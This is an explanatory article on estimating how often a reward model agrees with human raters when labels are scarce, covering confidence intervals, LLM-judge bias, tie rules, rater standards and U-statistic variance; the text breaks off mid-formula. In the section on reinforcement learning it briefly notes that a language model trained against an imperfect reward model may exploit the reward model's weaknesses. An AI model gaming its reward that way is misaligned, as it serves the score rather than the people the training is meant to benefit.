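# Estimating how often a reward model agrees with human raters when human labels are limited

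## What the agreement rate measures and why human labels limit it

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a numerical score that estimates how much people would like it. Developers of large language models use reward models instead of having people read and compare texts, both to train language models and to rank finished ones. The basic test of a reward model is its agreement rate, the probability that the reward model and a human rater put a pair of responses in the same order. Evaluators can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by asking people to judge some pairs. Because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, the estimate is often based on a few hundred of them.

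### From human choices to scores

The agreement rate is based on pairwise choices, in which a rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one language model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a current source. Developers collect comparisons like this because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook with the same title as the survey. The label records only which of the two responses the rater judged better, and both may be wrong.

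To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in one that produces a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability of a human choice:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

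Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a single score has no meaning alone. A reward model provides an ordering, so the standard test checks that ordering. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal text, is typical in using accuracy at predicting pairwise preferences as its primary metric.

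The main use of the finished reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model in training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, all without a human reading the responses. Liu and colleagues warn that if the reward model is imperfect, the language model may learn to exploit its weaknesses without improving by human standards. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. This limits the damage, but finding out how good the scores are still requires comparing them with human judgments.

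Ranking finished language models is the other use, and here there is some direct evidence that agreement matters. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, scored the responses of 18 language models with two reward models. One was a proprietary model from Arena, the company whose public leaderboards rank language models by users' votes; the other was a smaller public model. On coding prompts the proprietary model agreed with human raters 73.9% of the time and the public one 57.3%. A ranking built only from the proprietary model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Arena's public coding leaderboard, against 0.51 for a ranking built from the public model's scores. (Arena built the better reward model and also runs the leaderboard, so some of that difference may come from a shared view of what counts as good.)

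Higher agreement is hard to achieve. Arena's model was trained on more than five million human preference pairs and still disagreed with the raters on about a quarter of the coding pairs, partly because raters also disagree with one another. Harder tests produce lower scores. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could pick the right response from a set when different users want different things, and the best model scored 49.27%. That score is not directly comparable to the agreement rate, where random guessing scores 50%.

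### What 195 labels can establish

The 73.9% agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave its higher score to the response the human had picked. Li and colleagues calculated it from the prompts that had human votes, excluding ties, which left only 195 pairs for coding. Another 195 pairs of the same kind would have given a somewhat different percentage.

The standard error answers it: it is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from the luck of which pairs were in the sample. For a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ pairs,

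$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1 - \hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.739 \times 0.261}{195}} \approx 0.031.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here about 6 percentage points, from 67.7% to 80.1%. The 95% describes the procedure: if an evaluator repeated it many times with fresh pairs, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is called the interval's coverage. An interval labeled 95% with only 60% coverage is worse than no interval, because readers will trust it.

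The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same population. Pairs that share a prompt, a response or a rater violate this assumption, and an accurate interval is then usually wider than the formula gives.

DualEval's appendix reports rates for four domains without intervals. The i.i.d. formula supplies them, along with the number of labels that would bring each interval down to 2 points either way:

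| Domain | Human-labeled pairs | Agreement, proprietary model | 95% interval | Labels needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 67.7–80.1% | about 1,850 |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 81.6–93.4% | about 1,050 |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.2–77.8% | about 1,960 |
| Everyday queries | 376 | 74.2% | 69.8–78.6% | about 1,840 |

The numbers in the last column are large because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. Cutting the coding interval to a third of its width takes over nine times as many pairs. All four domains together would need about 6,700 labels, compared with the 891 in the study.

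Whether an evaluator needs a precision of ±2 points depends on the decision. An evaluator who only wants to show that a reward model agrees with raters more often than chance can stop at 195 pairs. Comparing two reward models is more demanding. Li and colleagues describe the proprietary model as substantially closer to human preference than the public one in every domain. Gaps of 15 to 17 points clearly support this in three domains, but the difference is doubtful in the expert-knowledge domain, where the public model agreed with the raters on 65.5% of pairs, 6 points below the proprietary model. It helps that both models scored the same 200 pairs, but the 6-point gap is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the models ordered fewer than about 19% of those pairs differently. Successive versions of one reward model will often differ by less than 6 points.

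### What a label costs

Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgment at about one dollar or more, sometimes above ten. At those prices, 6,700 labels cost roughly 7,000 to 70,000 dollars. A large laboratory can afford that once, but the expense recurs when the language model changes, because its responses change too and the old labels describe text it no longer writes. Lambert makes this point about training data, for which the best preference labels are on responses from the current family of models, but it also applies to testing.

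Human labels take time to collect as well as money. Companies that supply raters want work in areas such as mathematics and coding scheduled weeks ahead. Under a typical contract, the data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early data because they and the raters are still working out what the instructions mean. Lambert describes a contract of about half a million dollars as a smaller one. These contracts are for training data, which requires far more labels than a test, but a test needs the same skilled raters.

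Text to evaluate, by contrast, costs almost nothing. An item is one response to one prompt, and the pool is all the items or pairs available for evaluation. In DualEval, 18 language models each answered 300 open-ended coding prompts, giving a pool of 5,400 items, or 45,900 pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model can score the whole pool, but human labels are limited. The labeling budget, $n_b$, is the number of human labels the evaluator can buy, and it is normally a small fraction of the pool.

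### Two shortcuts

An evaluator with a small labeling budget can collect human labels for a random sample of pairs, compute the agreement rate from those and ignore the rest of the pool. With a proper random sample, the estimate is right on average and the confidence interval has roughly its stated coverage. But the interval is wide, as the table shows, and this method doesn't use what the evaluator knows about the unlabeled pairs to narrow it.

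The more tempting shortcut is to replace the raters with a language model. An evaluator shows the model both responses, asks it to judge them, and records which one it picks. That pick is a predicted label, a guess at which response a human would have chosen. By Lambert's figures, each label costs less than a cent, so judging all 45,900 coding pairs would cost under 460 dollars. An interval computed as if the pairs were independent, which they are not, would extend less than half a percentage point to either side of the estimate.

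But that interval surrounds the wrong quantity. The evaluator has measured how often the reward model agrees with the judge. Suppose the reward model agrees with humans on 74% of pairs and the judge agrees with humans on 75%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with each other when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.74 \times 0.75 + 0.26 \times 0.25 = 0.62.$$

The judge-based estimate is then 62%, which makes the reward model look much worse than it is. The estimate rises to 99% if the reward model and the judge make their mistakes on the same pairs as far as possible, and falls to 49% if they never make a mistake on the same pair. The true rate is 74% in every case, and judge labels alone contain no information about how much the mistakes overlap. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry because reward models and judges are both built from language models and can both favor, say,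 longer answers. Collecting more judge labels only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate, such as 62% or 99%, without moving it closer to 74%.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how inaccurate judge-only estimates can be on real votes. They wanted the share of comparisons in which users preferred Claude Opus 4 to a rival language model. This is a win rate rather than an agreement rate, but it also depends on human choices. In 414 comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the users' votes gave Claude a win rate of 49.6%. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the users on about 81% of the comparisons Claude won but only about 50% of those it lost. These rates are rough because they come from a tenth of the data, but they imply a judge-only estimate of around 65%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the judge-only 90% intervals never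 contained the true win rate. The same was true for both of the judges tested when the rival was Qwen3-235B.

Another judge, GPT-5.2, produced intervals that covered the true value almost every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was mostly luck, because its errors in the two directions happened to cancel. An evaluator with only judge labels could not have distinguished this lucky case from the hopeless one. Using only human labels was safe but nearly uninformative, because a tenth of the 414 comparisons is about 41 labels, which give a 90% interval of roughly 13 points either way.

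Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has the reverse. That suggests using both, with judge labels across the whole pool for precision and a limited number of human labels to measure and remove the judge's error. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, show how to do this for quantities that average over pairs of items, under a fixed labeling budget. Their method is general, and applying it to reward models takes some further derivation.

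The evaluator first decides which agreement rate to estimate, and for which population of prompts, responses and raters. A judge then predicts labels for the whole pool. The evaluator gives each item or pair a known probability of going to a human, higher where a human label is likely to be more informative, and uses these probabilities to draw a random sample within the budget. After collecting the human labels, the evaluator averages the predictions, adds the correction based on those labels, and computes a confidence interval, widening it where pairs share responses, prompts or raters.

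## Deciding which agreement rate to estimate

"Agreement with human raters" can mean several quantities, which can differ by more than 10 percentage points on the same set of responses. An evaluator has to pick one before buying labels, because the choice affects what the raters do. This means deciding what people will label, which pairs of responses count, whose judgment is the standard, and which prompts and responses the result should describe.

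### Choices and ratings

Suppose each label records which of two responses a rater chose. Let $A_i$ equal 1 if the reward model and the rater agree on pair $i$, and 0 if not. The estimated agreement rate is the average of the $A_i$.

Raters can instead grade single responses, for example from 1 to 5. A single grade can't agree or disagree with a reward model, whose scores have no fixed scale, so the evaluator compares items two at a time. Let $Y_i$ be the human rating of item $i$ and $S_i$ its reward-model score. The function

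$$h(i, j) = \mathbf{1}\big[(Y_i - Y_j)(S_i - S_j) > 0\big]$$

equals 1 when the rating difference and the score difference have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call a function like this a kernel, and they call its average over all pairs of items in a sample a U-statistic. This is the kind of quantity that Wang and colleagues estimate. Ratings go further than choices in one respect: 100 rated items form 4,950 pairs. But the pairs reuse the same 100 ratings, so they hold much less information than 4,950 separate choices.

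Some designs fall in between. For *EditScore* (2025), a benchmark for image editing, experts sorted each task's outputs into tiers, and the researchers turned the tiers into pairs. Five outputs in tiers of one, two and two give eight ordered pairs, because the two same-tier pairs are left out.

The kernel average is closely related to Kendall's tau, a much older measure of how well two rankings match. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. If there are no ties, every pair that isn't in the same order is in the opposite order. Tau is then twice the agreement rate minus 1, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows in a few lines of algebra, and

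$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 73.9% corresponds to a tau of 0.478, and random guessing corresponds to 0.

### Ties

Ties break this conversion. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give a small example from machine translation. People rate six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. System 1 scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it makes one mistake, on the last two. System 2 scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it orders the rated differences perfectly but invents differences among the four equal translations. Of the 15 pairs, people tied 6. Four reasonable rules give four different pairs of results:

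| Rule for ties | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs that people tied | 8/9 = 89% | 9/9 = 100% |
| Count every tie as disagreement (the kernel above) | 8/15 = 53% | 9/15 = 60% |
| Give every tie half credit, which equals (τ + 1)/2 | 11/15 = 73% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Give credit when both sides tie | 14/15 = 93% | 9/15 = 60% |

Only the last rule, which Deutsch and colleagues recommend, puts System 1 ahead. This rule causes a problem for reward models because their scores are almost never exactly equal. Two translation metrics with similarly continuous scores tied on between 0.1% and 1.3% of pairs, so the rule would mark them wrong on nearly every pair that people tied. Deutsch and colleagues propose treating any score gap below some threshold as a tie and choosing the threshold that gives the best result. This makes comparisons between systems fairer, but the evaluator is then testing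 the threshold along with the reward model.

The effect of the tie rule depends on how often raters give ties, which varies with the task. Deutsch and colleagues found that up to 53% of pairs were tied in expert translation ratings. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) found about 56% for ratings of language-model responses. Ties are less common when raters choose directly between two responses. In votes from Arena's public leaderboard, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of language models, rising to 21.1% when the two models were closely matched. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports 30 to 40% in three Arena datasets. These two papers' figures may differ because they use different datasets or define ties differently.

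Li and colleagues dropped ties, so their 73.9% for coding applies only to pairs with a clear human winner. If ties had made up 20% of all votes, counting each as half an agreement would have lowered the rate to 69.1%, and counting each as a disagreement would have lowered it to 59.1%. Dropping ties is defensible because a tied pair has no human order for the reward model to match, but it also makes the test easier because ties are most common in close comparisons. The evaluator should report the tie rate and the rule for handling ties with the result.

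The agreement rate also needs a rule for ties in the model's scores. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one translation metric's scores into a few buckets, its reported correlation rose by a large margin, even though the metric had not improved. Rounding had produced ties on hard cases, and the standard calculation left out any group of translations that were all tied.

### Pairs within a prompt and across prompts

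The 4,950 pairs from 100 ratings include comparisons between answers to different prompts, and the usual training method gives no reason to trust those. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss over pairs in which a rater preferred $y_k^+$ to $y_k^-$ as a response to prompt $x_k$:

$$L(r) = -\sum_k \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_k^+) - r(x_k, y_k^-)\big).$$

If we add to every score an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, the loss stays the same, because both scores in each difference change by the same $c(x_k)$. But the gap between the scores of responses to two different prompts, $x$ and $x'$, changes by $c(x) - c(x')$, which can be any number.

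Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 1 and 2, and two answers to a tax question 3 and 4. Adding 5 to both cooking scores preserves the order within each question but reverses all four comparisons between questions. Both versions of the model fit the training data equally well. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so it can't freely set the constant added to each prompt's scores, but the data doesn't favor constants that people would endorse.

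Averaging the kernel over all pairs would mainly measure agreement on responses to different prompts. The 5,400 responses in the DualEval coding pool form about 14.6 million pairs, and only 0.3% of these are responses to the same prompt. A reward model could do well on the other 99.7% by giving high scores to answers to easy questions, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

The main uses of a reward model don't need cross-prompt comparisons. Reinforcement learning uses a response's advantage, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines as its score minus the average score of the language model's responses. A constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt cancels in this subtraction. It also cancels in a comparison of two language models' average scores if both answered the same prompts. But an evaluator needs cross-prompt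 agreement if scores will be compared across prompts, for example to send the lowest-scoring 5% of all responses to human review.

Cross-prompt comparisons may be worth collecting as training data. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that the Bradley–Terry model was made for contests between randomly matched players, and that its theory doesn't restrict comparisons to one prompt. They trained reward models on 40,000 labeled pairs, either from the same prompt or from randomly chosen prompts, and used each model to pick the best of 500 responses. Across two datasets and six language models, the reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses. The gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when they were very different. Similar responses are common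 in practice, since pairs drawn at random had about the same average quality gap as pairs selected for similarity.

However, the raters in these experiments were simulated by another reward model with some random error added. That model scores every response on a single scale, so it can always rank a recipe against a piece of tax advice, which people may not be able to do. The experiments support using cross-prompt labels where raters can make such judgments consistently. A reward model trained on those labels would have meaningful cross-prompt scores, because the comparisons fix the prompts' constants relative to one another.

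For an ordinary reward model, the target should be agreement on pairs of responses to the same prompt. This removes much of the apparent advantage of ratings over direct choices between two responses. If the 100 rated items are two responses to each of 50 prompts, they give only 50 usable pairs, while 100 direct choices would give 100. Five responses to each of 20 prompts would give 200 pairs. The evaluator must also decide whether to weight pairs equally or prompts equally, which matters when some prompts have more responses than others.

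### One rater or the majority

Raters disagree, so an evaluator has to say whether the standard is a randomly chosen rater or the majority. Suppose the reward model matches the majority with probability $a$, and a single rater matches it with probability $q$, independently of the model. The model and the rater agree when both match the majority or neither does:

$$p = aq + (1 - a)(1 - q).$$

With $a = 0.85$ and $q = 0.80$, this is $0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71$. The same reward model has an agreement rate of 85% when compared with the majority label and 71% when compared with a single rater. Even a model that always matched the majority would agree with single raters only 80% of the time.

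A panel's majority vote lies between the two, because a small panel can miss the majority view of the whole population of raters. With the same $a$ and $q$:

| Human label | Chance that the label matches the population majority | Agreement with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 71% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 78% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 81% |
| Population majority | 100% | 85% |

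Reported disagreement is often at least this large. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters per pair, one rater matched the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. A predictor that was right whenever the panel was decisive and guessed when it was split would score only 76.7%. In *TripScore* (2025), which covers travel plans, two raters choosing among three possible verdicts agreed 71.7% of the time. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had three experts compare two research plans for each of 100 goals. Individual experts preferred the newly trained model's plan 70% of the time, but all three agreed on only 33 goals, compared with about 37 expected if each had chosen independently at random with 70/30 odds.

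Having raters discuss their labels can reduce disagreement. The *EditScore* raters worked in pairs and discussed their rankings, and a single pair's rankings matched the majority of the full group of experts more than 97% of the time. But discussion also changes the target from people's independent judgments to the ones they reach together. Leaving out some comparisons changes the target too. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a benchmark for spoken responses, uses the majority of three raters and excludes comparisons without a strict majority.

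The right standard depends partly on why raters disagree. If one rater missed a factual error, the majority is closer to the truth. If raters want different things, there may be no error to correct. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models this second case by giving each rater a separate set of values for the possible responses, while training pools everyone's choices into one score. If a pair splits these raters 60 to 40, no answer is correct for everyone, and a majority label leaves out the preference of the 40%. The standard can also be one user's preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which both responses were generally good but only one met a given user's stated needs. The best reward model picked that response about 76% of the time in its best domain.

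Evaluators sometimes solve the formula for $a$ and report the result as a corrected figure. *TripScore* uses a three-verdict version to turn a raw agreement of 60.3% into an estimated 68.9% agreement with the underlying truth. The correction depends on the independence assumption, which is doubtful because pairs that divide raters are often hard for reward models too. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with $a$ and $q$ both 0.95, and half are hard, with $a = 0.75$ and $q = 0.65$. The averages are still 0.85 and 0.80, but single-rater agreement rises from 71% to 74%, and the correction gives 90% instead of the true 85%.

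### A second rating or a new pair

The choice of standard also determines whether to have several people judge the same pair. Take the random-rater standard first, and let $\theta_i$ be the probability that a random rater agrees with the reward model on pair $i$. If an evaluator buys $N$ ratings in total and spends $m$ of them on each pair, with a different rater each time, the variance of the estimate is

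$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(m\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta_i) + \mathrm{E}\big[\theta_i(1 - \theta_i)\big]\Big).$$

The first term comes from differences between pairs, and the second comes from differences between raters of the same pair. The first term grows with $m$, so one rating per pair is best. In the example with $a = 0.85$ and $q = 0.80$, rating 1,000 pairs once gives a standard error of 1.43 points, and rating 500 pairs twice gives 1.59 points.

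This assumes that a new pair costs nothing beyond its rating. If someone has to write an expert-level prompt first, a second rating of an existing pair can be a better use of the money. Two ratings per pair give a lower product of cost and variance than one when preparing a pair costs more than $2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta_i)/\mathrm{E}[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]$ times the price of a rating. In the example, this threshold is about 57% of the price of a rating. For most reward-model tests, the prompts and responses already exist, so it is better to spend the money on rating new pairs.

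Under the majority standard, some pairs need a second rating. A 71% agreement rate with single raters is consistent with a model that matches the majority 85% of the time and raters who do so 80% of the time ($a = 0.85$, $q = 0.80$). It is also consistent with $a = 0.71$ and $q = 1$, or with $a = 0.92$ and $q = 0.75$. More single ratings would only measure the 71% more precisely. Second ratings can distinguish these cases because two independent raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 68%, 100% and 62.5% respectively. An evaluator who doesn't want to assume independence needs enough raters on each pair to establish a majority, which means at least three when the first two disagree.

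### This pool or future responses

The last choice is between a fixed-pool target and a population target. A fixed-pool target is the average agreement over a specific set of pairs, such as the 45,900 DualEval coding pairs. Labeling all of them would remove the sampling error from choosing pairs, and only more ratings of the same pairs could reduce the remaining uncertainty about raters. A population target is the expected agreement on new prompts and responses from the same source. Wang and colleagues estimate a population target, treating the items as independent draws. For this target, even a fully labeled pool is only a sample, so the confidence interval has to be wider.

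The agreement rate on a fixed pool of comparisons suits a benchmark, which compares reward models on identical material. A developer about to train a language model needs the agreement rate for the population the pool is drawn from, and the pool must resemble what the reward model will score. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 human choices from 6,120 people on responses from 20 language models. They noted that they could repeat the collection to reflect newer models and changed preferences. The new data would estimate the agreement rate for a different population.

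The agreement rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Weighting the four DualEval domains by their number of labeled pairs gives a rate of 75.3%, and weighting them equally gives 76.8%. For users who asked math questions half the time, the rate would be about 80%. The evaluator should fix the weights in advance, because choosing them afterward would let the evaluator pick the result.

### Agreement and results after training

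Even a precise, well-defined agreement rate may not predict how good a language model will be after training with the reward model. The most favorable evidence comes from Frick and colleagues, who trained the same language model with nine different reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Of the measures they calculated from human preferences, agreement on individual pairs best predicted those votes. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models, including a Kendall correlation, had almost no relation to them.

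Later studies mostly found a weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the language model trained with it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of human judgment. *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks for reward models that write out their reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, did not necessarily lead to better results. In that project, a small reward model tended to make the language model's answers longer, while one about ten times larger kept their length stable.

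Some of these correlations are weak evidence either way. On one *R-Align* benchmark, the reward models' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that even a real relationship would be hard to see. Ma and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 between their benchmark and results after two kinds of optimization, and describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor. But they compared only six reward models, and a rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

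It also makes sense for the link to be loose, because the agreement rate counts all mistakes equally, while some mistakes affect training more than others. Shang and colleagues show this mathematically for a simplified language model. A wrong score has little effect if the language model almost never writes the response. It usually also has little effect if it is below the average score for the prompt, because training moves away from such responses anyway. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, since training can otherwise get stuck on it. When the researchers stopped penalizing mistakes in which the rejected response scored below average, the adjusted agreement rate usually predicted results better, though still not well.

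Why a reward model prefers a response also matters. *R-Align* counted how often a reward model chose the right response for reasons that matched a reference explanation, and this measure correlated with later results at 0.92 or higher. The comparison included reward models that the researchers had trained to do well on the new measure, so the finding needs confirmation elsewhere. But it fits Frick and colleagues' data, in which a naive baseline based on length agreed with people 59.8% of the time on hard prompts, more often than five actual reward models. A language model trained on that baseline would learn to write at length, despite the baseline's higher agreement rate.

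The choice of test pairs greatly affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train a language model on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own culture-focused benchmark explained more than 60%. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompts predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any weak spot. Using the weakest category requires enough labels in every category, and the lowest of several noisy estimates will, on average, fall below the true minimum.

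## Estimating agreement from human labels alone

Once the evaluator has chosen a target, human labels alone are enough to estimate it. If raters choose directly between the two responses in separately drawn pairs, the standard error is that of a proportion. The standard error has to be calculated differently if raters score responses one at a time, because each rating then affects many pairs.

### Five responses by hand

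Suppose a rater gives five responses to one prompt the ratings 1 to 5, and the reward model ranks the same responses 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, where 5 is the highest score. With $n$ items, the U-statistic averages the agreement kernel $h(i,j)$ over all pairs:

$$U = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} h(i,j).$$

The statistic $U$ has order two because its kernel compares two items at a time. The five items form ten pairs. The model reverses two pairs, A and B and D and E, but orders the other eight as the rater does, so $U = 0.8$.

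| Response | Human rating | Reward rank | Pairs in agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The last column also averages 0.8. Each share estimates the item's first-order projection, $h_1(i)$, the probability that the rater and the model agree on the order of item $i$ and another item chosen at random. Most of the uncertainty in $U$ comes from variation in $h_1$ across items.

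Hoeffding introduced U-statistics in 1948 in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. He showed that they are right on average and that their errors approach a normal distribution as the number of items grows. His examples included rank correlations.

### Why shared items matter

Two variances determine the standard error. The first, $\zeta_2$, is the variance of the kernel. It equals $\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the true agreement rate, because the kernel is always 0 or 1. The second, $\zeta_1$, is the variance of $h_1$ across items, which is large when the reward model ranks most responses well but a few very badly.

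$\zeta_1$ is also the covariance between two pairs that share an item, such as (A, B) and (A, C). For a given A, the two results are independent, so they vary together only through $h_1(A)$. Each pair shares an item with $2(n-2)$ other pairs and has zero covariance with the rest. Adding up the variances and covariances of all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = \frac{4(n-2)}{n(n-1)}\,\zeta_1 + \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\,\zeta_2.$$

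This formula is exact even when pairs share items, as long as the items themselves are i.i.d. It still applies if 100 pairs all include response A, but it may not if 100 ratings come from one unusually strict rater.

The Hoeffding decomposition shows why the first term usually dominates. It splits the error into a sum over items and a remainder:

$$U - \theta = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h_1(i) - \theta\big] + R.$$

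The sum has variance $4\zeta_1/n$. The remainder $R$ is the average over pairs of $h(i,j) - h_1(i) - h_1(j) + \theta$, which is what is left of each pair's result after subtracting the effects of its two items. The variance of $R$ is $2(\zeta_2 - 2\zeta_1)/(n(n-1))$, which shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. Since a variance can't be negative, $\zeta_1$ is at most half of $\zeta_2$.

That limit also bounds the total variance. *Sharp upper and lower bounds on the variance of U-statistics* (Nikoo, Zhang and Leung, 2026) proves that, for kernels that compare two items, the variance lies between $4\zeta_1/n$ and $2\zeta_2/n$. The upper bound is the variance from $n/2$ independent pairs, the number available if each item is used only once. Using every possible pair therefore never makes the estimate less precise than using each item once.

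### Two hundred ratings

If a reward model has an agreement rate of 0.72, then $\zeta_2 = 0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.2016$. If $\zeta_1 = 0.02$, the shares $h_1$ have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. This value of $\zeta_1$ is plausible because $\zeta_1$ would be 0.028 if the model's ranking had no relation to the human one, and about 0.017 if ratings and scores followed a joint normal distribution with 72% agreement.

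An evaluator collects ratings for 200 independent responses to one prompt, which form 19,900 pairs. The variance is

$$\frac{4 \times 198}{200 \times 199} \times 0.02 + \frac{2}{200 \times 199} \times 0.2016 = 0.000398 + 0.000010 = 0.000408.$$

The standard error is 0.020, so an estimate of 72% would have a 95% interval of about 68% to 76%. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.003 and an interval of 71.4% to 72.6%, but intervals computed this way would contain the true agreement rate only about 24% of the time. Huang (2026) calculates exact coverage for another kernel in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* and finds it similarly poor.

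The 19,900 pairs give about the same precision as $0.2016/0.000408 \approx 494$ independent pairs, almost five times the 100 pairs we would get by using each response once. Kim, Wasserman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semi-Supervised U-statistics* that no other unbiased estimator based on the ratings alone has a lower variance. A narrower interval therefore requires more ratings or some other source of information.

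The simplest way to estimate $\zeta_1$ is to take the variance of the observed shares. With 200 items this estimate is about 3% too high on average, because each share is estimated from 199 comparisons. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) gives an unbiased estimate of the whole variance by subtracting the average product of the kernel over two pairs with no item in common from $U^2$. In small samples this estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. For the five responses above, it is $0.64 - 10/15 = -0.027$.

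Tied ratings need an adjustment if the evaluator drops them. The estimate is then a ratio of two U-statistics, the share of pairs that agree divided by the share that raters didn't tie. To get the standard error, the evaluator replaces $h_1(i) - \theta$ with

$$\frac{h_1(i) - \theta\,t_1(i)}{t},$$

where $t_1(i)$ is the probability that item $i$ and a random other item have different ratings, and $t$ is its average.

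### Ratings or direct choices

An evaluator who can afford $m$ labels can buy $m$ ratings or $m$ direct choices on separate pairs. The variance is about $4\zeta_1/m$ with ratings and $\theta(1-\theta)/m$ with choices, so ratings are more precise when

$$\zeta_1 < \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{4}.$$

At 72% agreement, the threshold is 0.0504. With $\zeta_1 = 0.02$, ratings give a much more precise estimate than the same number of choices, and it would take about 2.5 times as many choices to match that precision.

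Direct choices give a more precise estimate than the same number of ratings when the reward model's mistakes are concentrated on certain responses. Suppose 17% of responses are padded with filler. Raters rank all of these below the other responses, the reward model ranks them all above, and the two orderings otherwise match. The raters and the reward model then agree on 17% of a padded response's comparisons with other responses, and on 83% of an ordinary response's. The overall agreement rate is again about 72%, but $\zeta_1$ is 0.061, and matching the precision of direct choices would take about a fifth more ratings than choices.

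Price can change this result, since a rater reads two responses to make a choice and only one to give a rating. If a choice costs twice as much as a rating, ratings are at least as precise for the same money, because their variance never exceeds $2\zeta_2/m$. However, reading is only part of the cost. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) collected 47,320 pairwise judgments of answers, most around 250 words long, written from retrieved documents. They concluded that pairwise judgments were more cost-effective than ratings of single answers.

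The comparison changes again when the target is same-prompt agreement across many prompts. Ratings then have to come in groups from the same prompt, while each direct choice can come from a new one. Let $\tau^2$ here be the variance of the true agreement rate from prompt to prompt. With $k$ ratings per prompt and $m$ ratings in total, the variance is

$$\frac{k}{m}\Big(\tau^2 + V_k\Big),$$

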